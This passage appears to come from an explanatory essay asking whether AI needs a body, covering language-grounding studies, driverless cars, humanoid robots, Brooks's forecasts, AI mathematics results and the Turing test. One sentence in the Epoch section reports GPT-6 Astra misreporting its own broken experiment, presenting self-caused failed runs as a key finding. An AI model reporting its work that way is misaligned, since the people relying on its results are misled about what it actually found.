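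The octopus manages small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, vague praise is an adequate reply. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be no help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. They define meaning as a link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their view, a system that has only the words can't learn this link.

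When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they got useless replies. Current LLMs give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the example is now a poor test of what language models can do. A defender of the argument can answer that the octopus had heard only two people chatting, while an LLM has been trained on survival guides and could be repeating them. A better test would use a device nobody has written about. Someone could describe the catapult and ask what would happen with a longer arm or a heavier coconut. A system that reliably answered such questions about unfamiliar devices would have learned a good deal about how things behave, regardless of how it had learned it.

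One could also object that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows largely from their definition of meaning. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system with only language lacks it, whatever the system can do. But part of what people mean by a word seems to lie in how it relates to other words. A person born blind is in the octopus's position with respect to yellow. She has only heard people talk about it, but she knows that it is more like orange than like blue, that bananas are yellow and that cars need not be. It would be strange to insist that she doesn't know what "yellow" means, though she is missing something about it.

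She also has much that the octopus lacks, including a sense of touch, needs of her own, and people who want her to understand them. The comparison therefore weakens Bender and Koller's general principle more than their conclusion about machines. That conclusion covered only systems that learn from the form of language, and many current models also learn from images and human feedback.

### What LLMs recover about the senses

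Text contains a lot of information about the physical world. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks by applying a simple formula to the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained on text. This map-like knowledge is different from the sense of space that a person uses to reach for a cup. Other researchers have found that text-trained models can report the colours of common objects, identify red as closer to orange than to green, and draw rough shapes.

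In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Half were things that benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half were things like instruction manuals. All three gave more colours to the first kind, by similar amounts. Blind people's answers matched those of a sighted group fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. The average correlation between GPT-4's answers and those of either group was 0.5.

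When GPT-4 was asked why it had picked its number for the manual, it replied that "Most I've seen usually have a base color" and then described the rest. It had not seen any manuals in the ordinary sense. Sighted people give reasons like this, and the model had evidently learned to write like them, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that led to a journal article in 2025, reports the largest comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 4,442 words using the same instructions that people had received in earlier studies. Some ratings were about emotion or how easy a thing is to picture, and others were about how much people experience it through each sense or through movements of each part of the body. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and the human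 average.

| What the ratings were about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Features not tied to the senses or movement (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movements of the foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The models agreed with people less about the senses and movement, as the embodiment argument predicts. Xu and colleagues link GPT-4's improvement to its training on images. GPT-4 had improved more on features for which people's ratings were more closely related to sight (a correlation of 0.77). Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome LLMs as a way to separate what language teaches from what the senses teach.

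GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI published too little for anyone to isolate the cause of its improvement. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as having learned from text alone. Both descriptions might be true of different versions, but neither study could check. GPT-4's taste ratings also matched those of individual people about as well as people's ratings matched one another, which GPT-3.5's had not done. People's taste ratings have almost nothing to do with sight, so images are an unlikely explanation. More text or better training could have produced that improvement, and perhaps some of the others.

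The gap seems to persist in newer models, though it may be partly a matter of training. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed properties of concepts, this time with 21 LLMs. For abstract concepts, the models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's in how much they drew on categories such as the senses, inner states and social life. But the researchers found features corresponding to these categories inside two of the models, so the models apparently have some of the relevant information and use it differently.

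*Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, from August 2026, cites evidence that further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's ratings of other words. The models improved without having bodies, but their new information came from people who have them. A model that rates words better also hasn't necessarily learned anything about what the experiences are like. All these rating studies share that limitation because they measure whether a system can report what people associate with a word, which someone could do for a sense they had never had.

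### One source, the usual source or a necessary one?

There is good evidence that the body is *one* source of meaning, and the best of it comes from experiments that disturb the senses while people think. Ostarek and Bottini describe one in which people answered questions about words while looking at meaningless visual patterns. The patterns made them worse at judging whether a table is round, but not whether it is furniture. In another experiment, 205 people decided whether words referred to living things while doing a separate task with nonsense shapes. The more a word's meaning depended on visual experience, the more the shapes interfered. This interference would be hard to explain if the visual system played no part in understanding the words.

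Whether the body is the *usual* source of meaning depends on the kind of word and on whether "body" means the senses or movement. Sighted people normally learn what animals look like by seeing them, and people who have to rely on language learn less detail. The case is weaker for abstract words, which people can learn largely from conversation. It is also weaker for movement than for the senses. The best-known effect linking sentences to movement failed to replicate, and people born without hands can understand hand actions. Some experiments find that keeping the hands busy makes it harder to name tools or remember actions, but others have found no effect. These results are a problem for roboticists who put action at the centre of intelligence, since a camera can supply images to a system that never moves.

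Some versions of the claim that the body is necessary are stronger than others. People born blind are strong evidence that a person can understand words about a sense without having that sense, and Ostarek and Bottini consider it reasonable to rule out the view that thinking about a concept always requires simulating it. Supporters of grounding can agree. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* stresses that grounded cognition has never been the view that concepts can be grounded only in the body.

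A stronger doubt is whether anything with no senses at all could understand words. No human being can settle this, so LLMs are the only real test. Harnad still thinks grounding is necessary. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, he says LLMs completely lack it, and suggests they do so well because language on a huge scale has regularities that help them. By his definition, he is right about a system trained only on text, which can describe a zebra but can't pick one out.

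But Harnad also proposed a test for grounding in his 1990 paper, which was whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The test doesn't require the system to move or handle anything. A model that takes in photographs can pick out the zebra using a neural network that has learned to connect names with images, much as Harnad proposed. It still can't pass the test for some things people have words for, such as smells or the weight of a suitcase. But engineers can add the missing senses one at a time, and their absence doesn't show that words mean nothing to a system without a body.

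## How have promises about robots and driverless cars fared?

Engineers have been able to give machines cameras, microphones and moving parts for decades, but getting those machines to act well on what they sense has taken far longer than companies promised. These missed promises are probably the best evidence for critics of AI, because many of them included dates.

### Driverless cars, 2012 to 2020

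DARPA had already funded and dropped a self-driving vehicle in the 1980s, but the best-known promises date from the 2010s.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 |
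| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove almost all of them in 2021 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM closed it in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Enough new cars within a few years for a million trips a day | More than half a million trips a week in November 2026 |
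| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About 30 cars in Austin in 2025, each with a Tesla employee on board |

Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true, even late.

His count is so low partly because he holds companies to their original promises. In 2017 a "self-driving car" usually meant one that people could own and that needed no human help, on board or remote. Today it usually means a taxi that works within a limited area and can get help from remote staff. Engineers call a car "level 4" if it never needs a person to take over within a set area and weather conditions, and "level 5" if it has no such limits. No company claims to have reached level 5.

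### Waymo and its rivals in late 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest American service. In late October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities and listed another 15 as coming next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February it planned to add more than 20 cities during the year, but by October it had added about nine. Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet, reprinted in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to about 3,600 cars, roughly double an estimate from a year earlier. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) puts its traffic at more than half a million rides a week, or about 7% of the million a day that Waymo forecast in 2018.

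Waymo compared its crashes over some 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It found that its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 instead of about 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets for comparison, so these figures provide little evidence about freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The figures also can't show much about deaths yet, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed on the road.

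California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, without causing injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then paused all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, but the changes it made did not keep its cars out of construction zones.

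Remote staff also help the cars. California's data for the third quarter of 2026 show 161,824 stops at which they did so, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Brooks wrote in January that people believed help came every few miles. The state's data show it coming much less often, though they may leave out help that a car receives without stopping.

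A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's driverless cars can depend on human help. Their software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

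The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, although the division has other businesses too. In California, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger.

Waymo's rivals are far behind. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he cut this to about 60. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car following them. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that Tesla's service area in Houston covered about 250 square miles by late October, roughly as much as Waymo was adding to its territory in one week.

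People were right to distrust all the dates in the table, but driverless taxis do now work, if cars that get remote help count as driverless. A car that needs a person's advice every 200 miles isn't what Ford or Musk promised, but it does most of a taxi driver's job.

### Humanoid and household robots

Promises about humanoid robots now sound much like those made about driverless cars a decade ago. Musk said in July 2024 that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its factories in 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that the robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work there. The head of another company expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, but Brooks points out that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

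Brooks also overstated the case when he wrote in January 2026 that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. In November 2025, the humanoid maker Figure had reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The same month, Agility Robotics said that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. But both jobs consist of repeating a few movements in a place prepared for the robots. Agility's chief technology officer told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

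Homes are harder because each one is different. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned to have employees control it remotely for chores it couldn't do. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks complains that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people. He had yet to see a lab demonstration of a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered house with steps. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes.

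The best case for optimism comes from general robot-control models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements of a robot's arms. Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and pictures from the web, then train it on recordings of people operating robots. They hope one model will learn many tasks and apply what it has learned in new places, as LLMs do with language.

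In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence tested such a model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. The model controlled a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of similar robots in about 100 homes, and much more data from other sources. In the new homes, the robot could put dishes in a sink and tidy a bedroom, working for 10 or 15 minutes at a time. But it sometimes failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. It handled unfamiliar rooms better than any earlier household robot, but much worse than a ten-year-old would have.

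### Why hands are hard

Holding a glass between finger and thumb takes more information than a camera provides. If each presses with force *F*, friction can support a weight of up to 2μ*F*, where μ measures how well skin grips glass. To hold a weight *W*, each must therefore press with at least

*F* = *W* / 2μ

A small glass of water weighs about 3 newtons. If the coefficient of friction μ is 0.5, each of two fingers must press with 3 newtons of force to hold it, but if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, each must press with 6. A robot that always squeezed hard to be safe would crush a paper cup.

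People solve the problem by touch. Some nerve endings in the fingertips respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and the hand tightens before the object falls. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks cites an estimate that the hairless skin of the hand has 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

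He describes two videos from the Swedish laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

Robot hands have nothing close to this. Most are still either suction cups or two flat fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use.

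### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Brooks published his essay on 26 September 2025, as Edwards (2025) notes in *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*. It targeted companies such as Figure and Tesla, which were planning to train humanoids largely on video of people doing tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts or picked things up.

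Brooks thinks video is the wrong data, because it shows where fingers go but not how hard they press. Neural networks learned to handle speech, images and text so well partly because engineers already had good ways of recording them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

He also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. The usual method produces a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement. People seem instead to follow a plan, such as "get the match out, turn it round, strike it", and use touch to adjust each step.

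Having a person operate the robot gives only slightly better data than video. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, explains that operators usually can't feel what the robot touches or control its fingers separately, and that their movements are accurate only to within one to three centimetres. This is accurate enough for folding towels, which helps explain why robots fold so many of them in demonstrations. Holson's proposed tests for humanoids include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

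Figure replies that a humanoid sees from the same height as a person and has similar joints, so it can learn directly from everyday video. Many researchers would also cite what Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, called the "bitter lesson" of AI's history. General methods that use more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human ideas about the problem. Brooks concedes that LLMs mastered language without the grounding in the world that "everyone had expected" them to need. Experts could be wrong about touch in the same way.

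Surgery offers some evidence that sight can replace a good deal of touch. For more than twenty years, surgeons operated through da Vinci robots that gave them no sense of force, and they learned to judge the tension in a thread by how it looked. The woman with numb fingertips in Johansson's video also lit the match eventually. But she and the surgeons had spent their lives handling things, so their success doesn't show that a machine could acquire such skills without any touch.

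People who train robot models disagree about the value of human video for training. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in 2025 that human video and simulation can't replace large amounts of data from real robots. Brooks praises an MIT project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed beside their own. The person's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some of the forces on its joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. If data like this solves the problem, Brooks will have been right about video but could still be wrong about timing, since he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

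He isn't a neutral judge, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots. He writes that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over the work.

### Scoring a sceptic

Unlike most sceptics and promoters, Brooks published dated forecasts about cars, robots, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, and that many more would happen no earlier than a certain year.

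| Forecast from 2018 | His date | What happened | How it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (neural networks with many layers) | Between 2023 and 2027 | LLMs became that in 2023 | Right about the timing |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 | Right as worded, but the date was far too early |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space leave more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Blue Origin flew seven times in 2025, then paused for two years | Too optimistic |
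| A robot carries a package from a van to inside the front door, in a laboratory | No earlier than 2025 | Brooks had seen no plausible demonstration by mid-2026 | Right as worded, but too optimistic |
| A driverless taxi picks people up and drops them off anywhere in part of a big city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Too pessimistic, unless remote help disqualifies it |

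The forecast about the next big thing is his most impressive. He also said researchers would already have published papers on it, and the key paper behind LLMs had appeared in 2017. But he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs, and a year before he scored the forecast he thought it might be a mixture of neural networks and symbolic AI. He also scored himself generously, because LLMs are a form of deep learning.

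A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2040" beside every item in 2018 would have an almost perfect score today. Brooks knows this, and expects to mark his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, as "not wrong" when those years come, although he now thinks they were "wildly optimistic".

In mid-2026 Brooks also graded seven forecasts before their dates had arrived. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would end 2026 with ten cities and could not multiply that by five in a year. By late October it had 15. The 15 more it listed as coming next would still leave it well short of 50, so Brooks will probably be right. But the result also depends on how he counts cities, because Waymo's Phoenix service covers parts of Mesa and Chandler,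 which are separate cities also among the 100 biggest.

Brooks put the taxi forecast in the last row of the table under "hemming and hawing", his category for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what people were originally promised, instead of marking it wrong. He has a point, since companies had promised cars that drove themselves, and it would be unfair to let them claim success by changing the definition. But his forecast was about a service that can pick people up and drop them off anywhere, "even in a restricted geographical area", and riders in San Francisco had something close to that eight years before his date. A category like this can let a clearly wrong forecast count as neither right nor wrong. To his credit, he later agreed to count taxis with remote help towards the 50 cities, which makes that forecast easier to prove wrong.

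Brooks's forecasts about cars and robots have still been far more accurate than those of the executives on his chart, but his newer ones will be harder to check. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* predicts that "deployable dexterity" will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Brooks has not said how he would measure that, and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly in the meantime.

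### Is the body the missing part?

Moravec's paradox predicts slow progress with robots. That slow progress is poor evidence that intelligence needs a body, because the disappointing machines all have bodies. Brooks might reply that they have bodies in name only. He thinks current training ignores a robot's forces and inertia and treats it like a video game character. That could explain why a robot drops a cup, but it has little bearing on purely mental work.

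Driverless cars struggle mostly with interpreting what is happening around them. In November 2025, a Waymo car tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house in San Francisco while a nine-foot load was sticking out of the back. Brooks walked toward the car to make it reverse, but it tried to pass twice more. The car could steer and brake well, but it did not recognize what the people were doing or predict that the truck would soon drive away uphill. Brooks infers that a remote worker finally told it where to go.

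If so, the car had a body at the scene but lacked judgement, which someone at a desk supplied with only camera images and a mouse. The case doesn't show that a mind could do without a body entirely, because that person had grown up with one and knew about trucks and heavy loads.

Robots that handle objects give more support to the narrower claim that a machine can acquire physical skill only by acting. The robot-control model π0.5 was built on a network trained on web data, but it still needed hundreds of hours of practice data from real robots to do household chores, even clumsily. Figure and Tesla have bet a great deal of money that video can replace most of that practice.

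## Has AI without a body arrived?

Robots still struggle with household chores, but disembodied AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use the answer to estimate how many prime numbers there are below any given number.

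Alpöge didn't publish an ordinary paper. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. He instead released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed four things, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists:

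1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. Experts had already vetted the wording in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, agreed.

The checks leave no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why, and mathematicians may need years to extract the ideas.

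Alpöge guided Claude for months, so it is hard to say how much credit the software deserves. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is better evidence of what a model can do with little help. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. There were therefore about 234 full solutions, or one for every 17 problems the model was given. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

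djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be a matter of trying enough cases. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

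The results also extended to more practical mathematics. On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is a new method for linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that supplies enough of every nutrient. Existing methods with a guarantee of speed could need more steps if the prices and quantities had more digits, whereas the new method's guarantee depends only on the number of ingredients and nutrients. The other result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

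Solving famous problems doesn't necessarily produce useful knowledge. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) judged that AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery, but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. Still, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* points out that the leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago.

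In software, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its testers could think of and placed it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". The model is less reliable at operating ordinary programs through a screen. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

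### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades them by the standards it applies to staff, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October.

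A careful beginner would have avoided some of the mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it capped their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts but produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one.

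In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

"No model on any task" makes AI sound less capable than it is. In October, Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If the testers drop each task that AI masters, models will always fail the remaining ones. The rising scores and the particular mistakes are therefore better evidence than the number of tasks passed.

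Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Those agents used models older than Fable 5.2. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at a business school, asked Fable 5.2 for original academic research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the result "actually interesting and useful". One good result doesn't close the gap, but it suggests that the rejections may soon be out of date.

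A likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a computer can check which ones succeeded. Proof checkers and software tests can do this easily, but no comparable check exists for whether a research plan is worth following or a chart is clear. Automatic checking also lets a mathematician ignore the thousands of problems a model failed to solve, whereas an employer who receives a flawed report has to find the flaws.

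A body might not fix these mistakes. People learn to suspect that an experiment is broken by running experiments, getting things wrong and having colleagues point it out. They learn this through practice and by working in a group, which fits Harry Collins's view that people get their judgement from those around them better than it fits the view that they get it from having a body.

### What the economy shows

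Many people now use AI at work, though most of them don't use it every day. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

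AI's effect on the whole economy is hard to see. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while US employers normally lay off more than a million people every month.

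AI should show up first in programming, and two studies from 2026 point in different directions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer did double, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. But developers under such an order could also have split their work into smaller changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Writing code was apparently only one of the limits on how much useful software people produced.

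There are two main explanations for the weak economic effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models' work isn't yet good enough. If a model does 65% of what a task requires, someone still has to find and fix the rest, so the savings are small until the model is good enough. Kapoor and colleagues expect the effect to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), calling all three "normal" because even a transformative technology takes time to spread.

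If Hong and colleagues are right, businesses should hand over each kind of task soon after a model can do it properly, whereas Kapoor and colleagues' view implies long delays even then. Epoch began automating its basic charts almost at once, but a small research group that studies AI is not a typical employer.

### Raising the bar and lowering it

People often stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics would say "that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet", though writers usually misquote him as defining AI. Taken literally, his definition means no machine can ever be intelligent.

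However, it can be reasonable to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence. Before 1997, many people thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess like a champion. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion, though it could do nothing but play chess, and people learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. The AI effect is a mistake when people drop a test only because a machine has passed it, without learning anything about what the test measures.

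The Riemann hypothesis is a good case because people had said in advance why it mattered. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require either new mathematics or an unexpected link between existing fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes this and suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Such a model might still struggle to plan a wedding, so it is fair to doubt how general the ability is. But anyone who now says that the proof took no intelligence would need to explain why nobody expected that in March.

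The bar for AI can also be set too low. Haigh complained in 2025 that companies were calling one product after another AI. As Bender points out, the label now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, transcribe speech, recommend films and play Go, although these have little in common. By that standard AI arrived decades ago, but people who doubted the founders' promises were not denying that computers could recommend films.

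Both faults let people avoid being wrong. A promoter can count any useful program as the arrival of AI, and a sceptic can dismiss the same program as not real AI. The only way to prevent this is to specify beforehand what would count as AI.

### Five minutes with a stranger

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 a computer would do well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

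Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants were students and people recruited online. Each questioner chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. The table shows how often questioners picked the machine as the human. A result of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

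| System | Share of games in which questioners took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to act as a particular kind of person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told the same | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without that instruction | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without that instruction | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, questioners choosing between it and a real human identified the human only 27% of the time. It easily met Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he predicted.

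It is less clear what the result shows about intelligence. ELIZA, which nobody thinks was intelligent, did slightly better than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a personality to imitate, although its knowledge and reasoning had not changed. Many questioners made small talk instead of setting hard problems. The study shows that software without a body can pass for someone who has one when it talks about everyday life with non-experts for five minutes. It doesn't show that the software could keep this up for a week or take over the person's job.

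### Four definitions, different answers

Whether human-level AI exists depends heavily on which definition one picks.

| Definition | What it requires | Met by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | An average questioner identifies the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Yes, since 2025 |
| Chen, Belkin and colleagues | Broad ability across many subjects, with enough depth in each, at the level of an ordinary person | Yes, in their view |
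| Hendrycks and colleagues | The level of a well-educated adult in all ten areas of cognition | Not in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks | No |

Even a single definition can give different answers, depending on how it treats uneven abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories, but its scores in other areas brought its total to 57%. Under this kind of averaging, a system that scores 100% in nine areas and zero in the tenth gets 90%. Multiplying the ten scores instead gives zero, so strength in other areas can't make up for the missing ability. A scoring method between these extremes cuts GPT-5's total to about 24%, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. Harsher scoring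 makes more sense if a job needs all the abilities at once, as most jobs do.

### The case that it is already here

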